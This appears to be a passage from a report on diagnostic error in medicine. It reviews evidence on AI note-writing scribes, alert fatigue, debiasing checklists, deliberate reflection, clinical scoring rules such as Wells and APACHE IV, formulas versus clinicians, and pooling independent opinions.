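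Two randomised trials from 2025 provide the best evidence. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient doctors in Los Angeles to work with DAX Copilot, with Nabla or as usual for two months. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial in Wisconsin in which 66 clinicians started using Abridge in three waves, with those still waiting as the comparison group.

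| | DAX Copilot | Nabla | Abridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes | No clear change | 9.5% less | About 20 minutes less per 8-hour day |
| Exhaustion or burnout score | 0.32 lower (scale of 0 to 4) | 0.23 lower (scale of 0 to 4), possibly chance | 0.44 lower (scale of 1 to 5) |

Doctors in Los Angeles used the tools in only about a third of visits. If Nabla saved time only in those visits, it must have cut the time spent writing notes for them by roughly a third. In Wisconsin, the tool also seemed to reduce work outside normal hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed a few extreme values.

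Larger non-randomized studies also find modest time savings. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports on a comparison at five US academic institutions, where clinicians who adopted an AI scribe saved about 13 to 16 minutes per eight hours of scheduled work. Their work outside normal hours did not clearly change, and they saw slightly more patients each week. Hospitals that use the saved time for extra appointments give their doctors more decisions to make.

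The drop in exhaustion is harder to interpret because the clinicians knew whether they had the tool and rated their own exhaustion. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-institution study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved is unlikely to explain all of the fall in burnout seen in earlier studies. Clinicians may find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing. The Wisconsin team interviewed only ten people, all frequent users, and some of them described less mental strain and more attention to the patient.

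Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, combined three before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved after clinicians started using an AI note-writer. They calculate that the effect in a new setting could range from a 94% fall in the odds to nearly a fourfold rise. Most participants had volunteered early, so they may have been keener on the tools than their colleagues.

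### Note-writers in the emergency department

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department. After adjusting for differences between patients and doctors, it found that an AI scribe reduced documentation time by 73 seconds per visit during the shift but added 9 seconds per visit after it.

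This would come to about 24 minutes per shift if a doctor used the tool for all of 20 patients. In practice, doctors used it in 18% of visits, or less than five minutes' worth per shift. They also tended to use it for younger and less seriously ill patients, and never for the eight in the most urgent category. The analysis excluded the resuscitation area and any patient whom one senior doctor handed over to another. These results therefore provide little evidence about the situations in which overload is most dangerous.

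The benefit also depends on what the tool replaces. In a pilot that Wolfe and Welsh describe, emergency doctors spent 4.3 minutes on each adult patient's notes with an AI note-writer and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. The AI notes were similar in quality to the scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

### Errors in the notes, and the missing outcome

A wrong note can mislead the next clinician, as the false history of heart failure did. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. In Wisconsin, an LLM graded nearly 8,000 notes and gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy. The notes scored lowest, just under 4, for drawing the information together, the part of note-writing closest to diagnosis.

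A Veterans Health Administration study was less favourable. The Hospitalist reports that AI notes on five simulated cases scored lower than human notes on every measure of quality. The tools performed worst when there was background noise or the clinician wore a mask, both of which are common in emergency and intensive care. According to UW Medicine (2026), the AI notes were especially weak on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The Wisconsin notes scored well on thoroughness and usefulness, but we can't tell how good those scores are without grades for human notes on the same scale.

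Neither trial reported whether doctors made better decisions. The Wisconsin trial's twelve main and secondary outcomes covered wellbeing, time and trust in AI, and the one closest to patient care was whether patients came back within two weeks. The Los Angeles researchers want longer studies of the effects on quality of care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. *Comparing ambient scribes*, a 2026 trial by Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues with 160 clinicians, set out to compare two tools' effects on burnout, satisfaction and efficiency.

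A less exhausted doctor may well think more clearly, but this needs testing. Writing a note forces a doctor to put the findings in order, and in doing so they may notice one that doesn't fit the diagnosis. A tool that writes the note could remove this check without anyone realizing.

### Alert fatigue

Other AI tools add to the load. An alert interrupts the clinician, who has to remember the patient and decide whether the warning is right. If most warnings are false, clinicians start to dismiss them without much thought. This is called alert fatigue, and it can develop even in someone who has slept well.

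False alerts are hard to avoid when the dangerous condition is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an alert detects 80% of these cases but also goes off for 10% of the other patients. It would produce 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time.

The hospital could make the alert less sensitive, so that it detects 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly goes off for only 2% of other patients. Doctors would get about 32 alerts instead of 114, and more than a third would be correct, but the system would miss four more patients with sepsis. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of the original 16 correct alerts doctors were reading.

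Gong and colleagues include one study of an AI sepsis alert in a children's emergency department. Staff ratings of their workload rose from 43 to 57 on a 100-point scale after the alert was introduced. Gong and colleagues link the increase to alert fatigue and the work of checking the alerts. That is plausible, but a before-and-after study can't rule out a busier season as the cause.

Decision support doesn't always have this effect. In simulations, a tool that guided doctors through the care of sick children roughly halved the mental effort they reported, and another for massive blood transfusions also reduced workload. Both tools helped clinicians with a task they were already doing, whereas an alert can arrive while they are doing something else.

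### A tireless tool and a tired checker

Greengrass argues that AI performs consistently, unaffected by fatigue or information overload. Software doesn't need sleep, so this is true of fatigue in a narrow sense, but the claim about overload is doubtful even on Greengrass's own account. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and may lose the earlier part of a long record when it reaches that limit. Greengrass also accepts that LLMs can perform relatively poorly on real, unedited clinical data, and that clinicians then have extra work correcting misleading suggestions.

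An emergency doctor with one minute to read a patient's medical record could benefit greatly from a good AI summary. But Taylor and colleagues warn that early LLM summaries varied a lot and that a tool may fail to pick out the essential facts. The doctor would not have time to check the record for anything the summary left out.

Fatigue still matters when a clinician has to approve the AI's output. Gong and colleagues point out that AI turns the clinician from an author into a supervisor, and that people are poorly suited to long periods of monitoring. Fluent text makes monitoring harder because it gives few signs of error. In the rational inattention model, tired people fall back on whatever they expect to be right. If the tool is usually right, they default to accepting its answer, so fatigue could increase automation bias.

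AI can still be useful at night, even if tired doctors miss more of its mistakes. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases. A rested doctor misses two of those mistakes, while a tired doctor misses six, three times as many. But if the tired doctor would have made 12 errors working alone, using the tool still halves the number of errors.

To find out whether real tools work this way, researchers would have to compare tired and rested clinicians, both with and without AI, and record how many of the tool's mistakes each group caught. None of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of automation bias or of the effort of checking AI output.

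## Do training, checklists and deliberate reflection reduce errors?

If tired or hurried clinicians fall back on habit, one remedy is to change how they think. Medical schools and hospitals have taught doctors about biases, given them checklists and asked them to reconsider a diagnosis before acting on it. These remedies slightly improve accuracy on written cases. They work better when they have doctors review the patient's findings or remind them of a disease they had overlooked, while warnings about bias have done little. There is hardly any evidence on whether patients benefit.

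The best overall estimate comes from *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), which pooled 29 experiments with 2,732 medical students and professionals. Excluding three studies that trained people with the tool first, it found an average gain of 0.20 standard deviations. If doctors get half the cases right on average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, this would mean one more correct diagnosis in every 20 cases. The analysis did not establish which kinds of tool worked best, so we have to look at individual trials for that.

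### Teaching doctors about biases

*Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) describes a lecture that teaches first-year emergency doctors about fast and slow thinking, then about common biases, the situations in which errors are most likely, and strategies for countering bias. The hope is that a doctor who knows about premature closure, for example, will notice when they are about to settle on a diagnosis too soon.

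It is a lot to expect doctors to recognize their own biases. The physicians whom Zwaan and colleagues tested could not agree on which biases were present in a written account of someone else's reasoning. A doctor in the middle of a case has less time and has to judge their own. Advice to match the remedy to the bias has the same problem, because it only works if somebody can tell which bias is present. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* suggests delaying the final decision to counter anchoring, and deliberately searching for contrary evidence to counter confirmation bias.

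The largest recent review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), covers students in general, not doctors. It found that training reduced biased answers by 0.26 standard deviations, though representativeness bias seemed hard to shift. The reviewers had doubts about the quality of every trial, and they don't know whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom. A student who practises base-rate problems may not think of base rates when seeing a breathless patient a year later.

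### A checklist against bias

Cognitive forcing makes doctors stop at a set point and answer questions that counter common biases, so they don't have to notice the bias themselves. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist called SLOW.

1. **Sure?** The doctor asks how certain the diagnosis is, to counter overconfidence.
2. **Look, lacking, link.** The doctor looks at the findings again, asks what is lacking and checks whether everything fits together. This step targets several biases.
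3. **Opposite.** The doctor asks what would follow if the diagnosis were wrong, to counter anchoring.
4. **Worst case.** The doctor considers the most dangerous possibility, to avoid ending the search at the first plausible answer.

Volunteers ranging from medical students to consultants worked through ten written cases online, each meant to trigger a particular bias. Half of them, chosen at random, had to complete the checklist after every case. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the group without the checklist, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

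The researchers wanted usable answers from 168 people but got them from only 76 of the 300 who started. The result is still informative despite the small sample, because the margin of error rules out an improvement of even half a case in ten. A stronger objection is that people may not have used the checklist properly. The checklist group took about 25 minutes in total, compared with 23 for the control group, and the researchers suspect that some clicked through the prompts.

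Some cases also needed knowledge that the prompts could not supply. All but one of the participants got the base-rate case wrong, and a prompt to reconsider won't help a doctor who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the frequency of a disease.

In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud as they solved the cases, and most used SLOW and liked it. Some returned to the start of a case and saw it differently, and others kept a wrong diagnosis but made a safer plan. A safer plan could matter to a patient, but the trial counted only correct answers. The interviews can't show whether SLOW helps either, since people often like tools that don't improve their accuracy.

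Another checklist, TWED, covers threats to life or limb, what else the illness could be, the evidence, and factors such as the doctor's own tiredness. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, reports that TWED raised scores from 12.5 to 18.5 out of 50 in a study with five cases. A similar study with ten cases found no improvement.

### Deliberate reflection on one patient

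In deliberate reflection, doctors compare their first diagnosis with alternatives, finding by finding. This is meant to prevent premature closure and confirmation bias, but doctors follow the same steps whichever error is involved, so it is closer to decision hygiene than bias training is. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* (Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure.

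1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. Return to the case and list the findings that support the diagnosis.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings you would expect if it were right but that are missing.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for a third.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man who had a knee operation three weeks ago has been breathless for two days, with chest pain that is worse when he breathes in. He has a mild fever, a fast pulse and low blood oxygen. He has no cough, his breathing sounds the same on both sides, and his left calf is swollen. A chest X-ray shows a small shadow at the base of the right lung. The doctor first diagnoses pneumonia.

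| Diagnosis | For | Against or unexplained | Expected but missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Fever, pain, low oxygen, shadow on the X-ray | Swollen calf | Cough and phlegm |
| Pulmonary embolism | Recent operation, swollen calf, fast pulse, low oxygen, pain | Nothing that rules it out | Coughing up blood, though many patients don't |
| Collapsed lung | Pain, breathlessness | No air around the lung on the X-ray; fever and swollen calf | Sudden onset, quieter breathing on one side |

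The doctor now ranks embolism first, pneumonia second and a collapsed lung third, and orders a CT scan. The swollen calf was in the case from the start, but the doctor had no reason to think about it when considering pneumonia.

The table also shows how much the method depends on the doctor's knowledge. A clot in the lung can cause a mild fever and a shadow on an X-ray. A doctor who didn't know this would enter both findings as evidence against a clot, and might finish the exercise more certain of pneumonia.

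### Why reflection can spoil a right answer

Reflection has worked best on difficult cases. In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008), 42 junior doctors in Brazil diagnosed 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection improved accuracy on the complex cases and made no difference on the simple ones.

Deliberate reflection can also protect doctors from a misleading suggestion. *From Classroom to Clinic* describes a study of 79 junior doctors who read cases that came with a referral diagnosis. Reflection reduced their acceptance of misleading diagnoses from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the referral diagnosis was correct, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.0%. If reflection had merely made doctors suspicious, accuracy would have fallen in these cases.

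Reflection helps more in hard cases than in easy ones partly because doctors start with more wrong diagnoses to correct and fewer right ones to abandon. Suppose reflection leads a doctor to correct 20% of wrong first diagnoses but also to abandon 10% of right ones. In 100 hard cases, a doctor who first gets 40 right would correct 12 wrong diagnoses and abandon 4 right ones, for a net gain of 8. In 100 easy cases, a doctor who first gets 90 right would correct 2 and abandon 9, for a net loss of 7.

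Reflection can lead students to replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave 186 students four cases. One group wrote down only a first impression, and the others also had to consider either two or six alternatives. The final diagnosis was right in 47% of cases with first impressions alone, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six, differences that could be due to chance. Students who reflected changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right diagnoses to wrong ones.

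These cases were hard, so there were plenty of wrong answers to correct. The students had written down the right disease somewhere in about 70% of cases, but often could not tell that it was the answer, which again suggests that they lacked knowledge.

One experiment seems to contradict the rule about hard cases. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 61 final-year students 12 pictures of skin conditions. Those who reflected ended with 49.7% correct, compared with 38.4% for those who did a crossword instead. About half of that gap was there before anyone reflected, so reflection probably added about 6 points. The clear advantage was on the easier pictures, with 77% correct compared with 60%, though even these were often misdiagnosed without reflection. On the harder pictures both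 groups got only about a fifth right, perhaps because the students did not know the diseases well enough to recognise them on a second look. Reflection may therefore help most with cases of middling difficulty, where a doctor's first answer is often wrong but the doctor knows enough to find the right one.

Doctors also don't seem to pick up the habit of deliberate reflection easily. Kuhn and colleagues had junior general practitioners study three worked examples and explain the method on video to an imaginary colleague. One to three weeks later, without instructions to reflect, they were no more accurate on new cases than doctors who had only practised diagnosing. Only 56 doctors completed both sessions, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, a hospital that wants doctors to reflect would be wise to build the steps into their work.

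### Checklists that supply knowledge

A content checklist lists the diseases that could cause a symptom, and often marks those that doctors commonly miss or that are dangerous to miss. A doctor might use one for chest pain as follows.

1. Examine the patient and write down the likely diagnoses.
2. Read the prepared list, which would include a heart attack, a pulmonary embolism, a torn aorta and a collapsed lung.
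3. For each disease, ask whether the findings make it unlikely enough to dismiss.
4. If they don't, decide whether to test for it.

Such a list would have included a collapsed lung as a possibility for the emergency doctor in Jersey, who first suspected inflammation around the heart and then a pulmonary embolism. A list can help whether a doctor never learned about a disease, forgot it, or fixed on another one too early, so it is useful even when nobody can tell which of these happened. For the same reason, a checklist's success doesn't prove that bias was the problem.

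A study by Shimizu, described by Al-Khafaji and colleagues, supports the knowledge explanation. Lists of diagnoses for particular symptoms raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, while a more general checklist made no difference. In a randomised trial by Kok, a checklist of things doctors often overlook on X-rays raised the share of abnormalities they found from 41.9% to 50.1% on images with more than one abnormality.

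Other checklists list the steps of a task, such as measuring the heart rate and each interval on an ECG. In one randomised trial by Sibbald, doctors corrected 27% of their ECG errors with a checklist and 4% without one.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues found 14 studies that tested how checklists of any type affected diagnosis, and seven showed a clear improvement. Checklists that included tasks improved diagnosis in five of seven studies, compared with four of ten for checklists that addressed thinking. This comparison is weak evidence about content checklists, because the reviewers put lists of diagnoses and reminders about bias in the same "cognitive" category. They also counted some checklists in both groups.

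Study design seems to affect the results as much as the type of checklist does. Four of five before-and-after studies found a benefit, but only two of six randomised trials did. In a before-and-after study, doctors diagnose a case and then try again with the checklist, so some of the improvement may come from the second look.

### The diagnostic time-out

A diagnostic time-out is a second look at a diagnosis before the doctor acts on it or hands the patient over. The doctor stops, reviews the findings and asks whether the diagnosis still fits. This is meant to prevent premature closure and to catch a doubtful diagnosis before colleagues start to treat it as settled.

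In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues came close to testing this with 167 physicians who had just taken a Swiss specialist exam. The physicians diagnosed eight difficult cases quickly, then saw each case again and gave a final diagnosis. One group got no further instructions, which is much like a time-out. The others had to write down evidence for their first diagnosis, evidence against it, or both.

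After a second look, average accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose from 0.21 to 0.23 in the group without instructions and by slightly more in the other three groups, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. The second look took about two minutes, compared with five to seven for full deliberate reflection in earlier studies. At that rate, doctors would spend about 50 minutes on second looks for each extra correct diagnosis. These were hard cases, and each extra correct diagnosis would take longer with routine patients.

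These physicians had to give a fast first answer, which may have left more mistakes to correct than usual. This could also help explain why Norman and colleagues found no benefit from telling doctors to be careful. *Think Twice* argues that reflection works when doctors return to check an earlier answer, and that a general instruction to take care doesn't prompt the same search for mistakes. In an earlier experiment, doctors improved when they could review the patient's findings but not when they had to reconsider from memory. The argument in *Think Twice* is plausible, but the students in Lambe's experiment also returned to their first answers and did no better.

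### From written cases to patients

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives several reasons why experiments may overstate the value of checklists. Researchers tend to recruit students and junior doctors, who seem to benefit more than experts, and to choose cases that are harder than most in ordinary practice. They also make participants use the checklist every time, whereas busy clinicians may skip it. Saving the checklist for hard cases is difficult because doctors often can't tell in advance which cases are hard.

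Checklists can also lead doctors to order more tests. In the earlier D-dimer example, 480 of 1,000 low-risk patients had a false positive result. Prompting doctors to consider an embolism in every patient with chest pain could lead to unnecessary scans for many of them. Experiments that score only the final diagnosis would not measure this harm.

Written cases may also understate some benefits. The findings are fixed, so a doctor who realises that something is missing can't look for it. On a ward, a doctor reflecting on the woman with tuberculosis could have gone back to her with an interpreter and asked about night sweats.

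There is little evidence from clinical practice. A retrospective study by Pan, from the checklist review, found that diagnoses of abdominal pain were right 94.8% of the time with a checklist and 82% without in one group, and 95.3% and 86% in another. The study did not assign the checklist at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. *Diagnostic Reboot*, a proposal for improving diagnostic reasoning, says that data on slower, more analytical thinking are especially scarce for hospital inpatients. In surgery, *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* found only two studies on strategies against bias and rated the overall evidence as low quality.

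None of the trials of SLOW, deliberate reflection or second looks measured whether patients recovered faster or suffered less harm, partly because such a trial would have to be very large. If a remedy cut harmful diagnostic errors by a tenth, from the 7.2% of patients in the Boston study to about 6.5%, researchers would need roughly 19,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would probably need more in practice, because reviewers often disagree about whether an error occurred, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

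## What do scores, guidelines and independent second opinions achieve?

Reflection and checklists depend on how well a doctor uses them. A hospital can also change the procedure for making decisions. It can have clinicians judge the parts of a problem before the whole, show them information in a set order, have them follow a fixed rule, or combine their separate opinions. Fixed rules have the strongest evidence, having matched or beaten expert judgment in nearly all of 136 studies. Pooling independent diagnoses also raises accuracy a lot, though the evidence so far comes mainly from written cases.

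### Judging the parts before the whole

Experts are often better at noticing findings than at combining them. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors scored separate features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined their feature scores did predict survival, so the scores contained useful information that was lost in the overall ratings. The formula may look more accurate than it is, because it was fitted to these same patients.

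Structured judgment is meant to prevent this loss. For a patient with chest pain, a doctor could separately rate the risk factors for a clot, the signs of a clot and how well pneumonia explains the findings, writing down each rating before giving an overall opinion. Rating the parts first also guards against confirmation bias.

Splitting a judgment can also separate facts from values. Dawes describes a 1970s dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Policymakers chose the criteria, such as the risk to bystanders, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on them. Adding the ratings with equal weights led to a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. In intensive care, doctors could estimate a patient's chance of survival while the patient or family says what kind of survival would be acceptable.

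Sequencing means controlling the order in which a clinician sees information. A radiologist could read an X-ray and record a first opinion, then open the referral note and revise the opinion if necessary. An emergency doctor could take a breathless patient's history before reading that the nurse suspects heart failure. This would keep the first judgment independent without withholding useful information. But it takes longer, and a radiologist who doesn't know the symptoms may look in the wrong place. The case for sequencing rests mostly on evidence that referral diagnoses can mislead doctors, and that evidence does not show how much changing the order would help.

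### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or statistical formulas predict better from the same data. About 20 studies existed at the time, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after later researchers corrected one result that had seemed to favour clinicians.

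One of the medical studies, by Wittman in 1941, compared two ways of predicting how well patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Psychiatrists predicted each patient's response at a staff conference, and a scale predicted it by adding up 30 items. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. The scale's weights came from earlier studies and the researcher's judgment, not from a statistical fit. Many of its items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, so the scale replaced only the final step of combining the observations.

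Grove and Meehl summarised 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one prediction method as better than another only when the difference in accuracy was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct.

| Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 |

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full analysis, puts the average advantage of formulas over clinicians at about 10%. This is more striking because the clinicians had extra information in most of the studies. Their experience made little difference. Similarly, in a later review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods and 10% favoured clinicians.

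These comparisons cover only a narrow range of problems. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl considered only problems with a few possible outcomes and a fixed set of data. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and working out a differential diagnosis from scratch is one.

Recht also argues that formulas win almost by definition, because researchers score both formulas and clinicians on average accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have identical data and 30 of them will die. A rule that predicts survival for everyone is right 70 times. A clinician who knows that 30 will die, and picks 30 at random, is right only about 58 times. The clinician can beat the rule only by knowing something about individual patients that isn't in the data. The studies that gave clinicians extra information are therefore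 more informative, and in those studies the clinicians usually failed to gain from it.

### Why consistency can beat an expert

Dawes went further and argued that even crude formulas beat experts. In one of his examples, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic (an older term for less severe disorders). The table shows how closely each method's answers matched a later diagnosis based on fuller information, where 1 is a perfect match.

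| Method | Correlation with the later diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Psychologists, on average | 0.28 |
| Formulas that imitated each psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formulas with random weights | 0.30 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.34 |
| Formula with fitted weights, tested on other patients | 0.46 |

Researchers modelled each of 29 psychologists by finding the weights for patients' scores that best reproduced the psychologist's past answers, then applied those weights to every patient. Twenty-six of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Each model always gave the same answer to the same scores, though it contained no knowledge that the psychologist lacked.

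A short calculation shows why that helps. Think of each judgment as a steady policy plus noise that has nothing to do with the patient's outcome. Then:

accuracy of the judgments = accuracy of the policy × √(share of the variance that comes from the policy)

If the policy has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and accounts for 64% of the variance in a doctor's judgments, the judgments correlate with the outcome at 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40. Applying the policy without the noise raises the correlation to 0.50.

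The random weights did almost as well as the imitated ones, which suggests that the psychologists' judgement of how much each score mattered added very little. But Dawes randomised only the size of each weight and kept its direction, so a worrying score always counted as worrying. Someone still has to know whether each finding makes a diagnosis more or less likely, because a rule that treated a swollen calf as evidence against a clot would be dangerous however consistently it was applied.

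Equal weights are a good choice when data are scarce. Dawes says that a formula needs at least 15 to 20 cases per item before fitted weights do better. The psychiatric study had 861 patients for 11 scores, and fitted weights clearly did better. In a study of 90 students with ten items each, equal weights did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.57 for fitted weights. Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores did less well than fitted formulas across the 136 studies. Dawes, however, had first put every item on a common scale. Otherwise, an item measured in hundreds would far outweigh one measured in single digits.

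### A bedside score, worked through

The Wells score estimates how likely a pulmonary embolism is. It can be applied to the invented 58-year-old from the exercise in deliberate reflection, who had a knee operation three weeks ago and whose doctor first diagnosed pneumonia. For this example, we assume that his pulse is 110 and his swollen calf is tender.

| Item | Points available | His points |
|---|---|---|
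| Signs of a clot in a leg vein | 3 | 3 |
| Embolism at least as likely as any other diagnosis | 3 | 0 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Surgery in the past four weeks, or at least three days in bed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 | 0 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 | 0 |
| Active cancer | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6** |

A guideline sets out what to do at each score. In the common two-level version, patients who score above 4 should have a CT scan, and those who score 4 or less should have a D-dimer test first. This man needs a scan even though his doctor favours pneumonia and has given no points for the second item, so the score corrects for premature closure without anyone having to notice the bias.

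The score would have been less decisive for the Swiss patient whose doctors also suspected pneumonia. Her earlier clots were worth 1.5 points. Assuming no other item applied, her total would have been 4.5 if her doctors thought an embolism at least as likely as pneumonia and 1.5 if they didn't, so it would have depended on the judgment they got wrong. Even at the lower total, the guideline recommends a D-dimer test, which is often positive in patients with inflammation, and a positive result would have led to a scan. Following the guideline would probably have been safer than observing her.

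But a doctor who never thinks of an embolism won't calculate the score. A hospital can reduce that risk by requiring the score for every patient with unexplained chest pain, though this produces more false alarms.

### The intensive care comparison

*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* compares physicians with APACHE IV, a formula that predicts death in hospital from the patient's age, illnesses and measurements such as blood pressure. The data came from 827 patients at a Dutch hospital. APACHE IV had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83, and the physicians had 0.68. The AUC is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

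Physicians' and APACHE IV's predictions were based on different information, so the gap between them may not be as large as it looks. In the original study, *The simple observational critical care studies* (Cox, Onrust and colleagues, 2021), physicians made their predictions within three hours of admission. APACHE IV normally uses the worst measurements from the first 24 hours, by which time some patients have plainly improved or got worse. Physicians also gave predictions for only 507 of the 827 patients, though those patients were about as ill as the rest.

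The answer format probably matters even more. Physicians could say only whether they expected the patient to survive, so a patient with a 2% risk of death and one with a 40% risk both got a "yes". APACHE IV could rank them. If its scores were also reduced to yes or no, with death predicted for 17% of patients as in the physicians' answers, its AUC would fall from 0.83 to about 0.70, hardly better than theirs. This estimate assumes that the scores follow normal distributions.

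So the comparison is weak evidence that the formula predicts better than physicians, although it does show the value of a graded risk that anyone can reproduce. Physicians did much better in a Belgian study of 162 surgical patients, where Bogaert, Depauw and colleagues (2022) report an AUC of 0.90 for physicians' predictions of death in intensive care (*Accuracy of ICU nurses versus physicians and impact of ICU experience*). But that study was small, with only about 20 deaths, and its patients and outcome were different.

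### Broken legs

Meehl knew that a formula can leave out an obvious fact. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90% figure when predicting whether he will go.

*The logic of medical reasoning* (Pietarinen and Stanley, 2025) describes a case that could serve as a medical example of the broken-leg problem. A 54-year-old man had sudden, severe chest pain while walking downstairs, and his doctors first considered a heart attack. Then one of them heard a soft heart murmur, and a scan showed a tear in the aorta. His family had a history of a rare inherited disease that weakens blood vessels. A score for heart attacks or embolisms has no item for that family history, and treating him for a clot could have made the bleeding worse.

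People see too many cases as broken-leg exceptions. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* cites research from other fields in which people overrode formulas so often that they became less accurate. Suppose a rule answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases. A selective doctor overrides it five times and is right in four of them, which raises the number of correct answers to 83. A less selective doctor overrides it 25 times and is right in eight, but replaces 17 correct answers with wrong ones, so the number falls to 71. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor overrides.

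Clinicians are tempted to override a formula when it makes a glaring mistake. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made "obvious errors", although nobody had found a clinician who did better overall. The clinicians presumably noticed the formula's errors more easily than their own.

Meehl proposed letting clinicians claim exceptions and then checking how often they were right. A hospital could ask doctors for a written reason each time they override a score, and later compare both the doctor's judgment and the score with what happened. If the same reason repeatedly proves right, it should be added to the score. This could be worthwhile, because the British intensive care doctors who marked patients as "expected to die" seem to have noticed something that the severity score missed.

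### Why independence matters

Where no good rule exists, several clinicians can judge the same case and someone can average their answers. How much this reduces noise depends on how far their errors overlap. If n opinions each have a standard deviation of σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of n opinions, which consists of n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides this variance by n². The table shows the square root of the result, which is the standard deviation of the average, for σ = 20 percentage points.

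| Number of opinions | Spread if errors are independent (ρ = 0) | Spread if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 14.9 |

With ρ at 0.5, even a thousand opinions would not bring the spread below 14.1. Two independent opinions are therefore as good as any number of opinions whose errors overlap this much. Errors overlap when doctors read the same misleading note, trained in the same place or heard each other's views first. If the consultant speaks first on a ward round, for example, five people may give little more than one independent opinion. A second doctor should therefore record an opinion before learning the first doctor's.

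The gain from combining independent opinions can be small. In Cox and colleagues' data, the combined predictions of a student, a nurse and a physician had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for physicians alone. The three had answered independently, but any two of them agreed about 90% of the time, partly because most patients survived and most predictions were of survival.

Averaging opinions also doesn't remove a bias that clinicians share. Clinicians tend to overestimate how long patients with incurable cancer will live, according to *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology*. The average estimate from a panel of ten would therefore still be too high, but a formula checked against real survival times can correct the bias.

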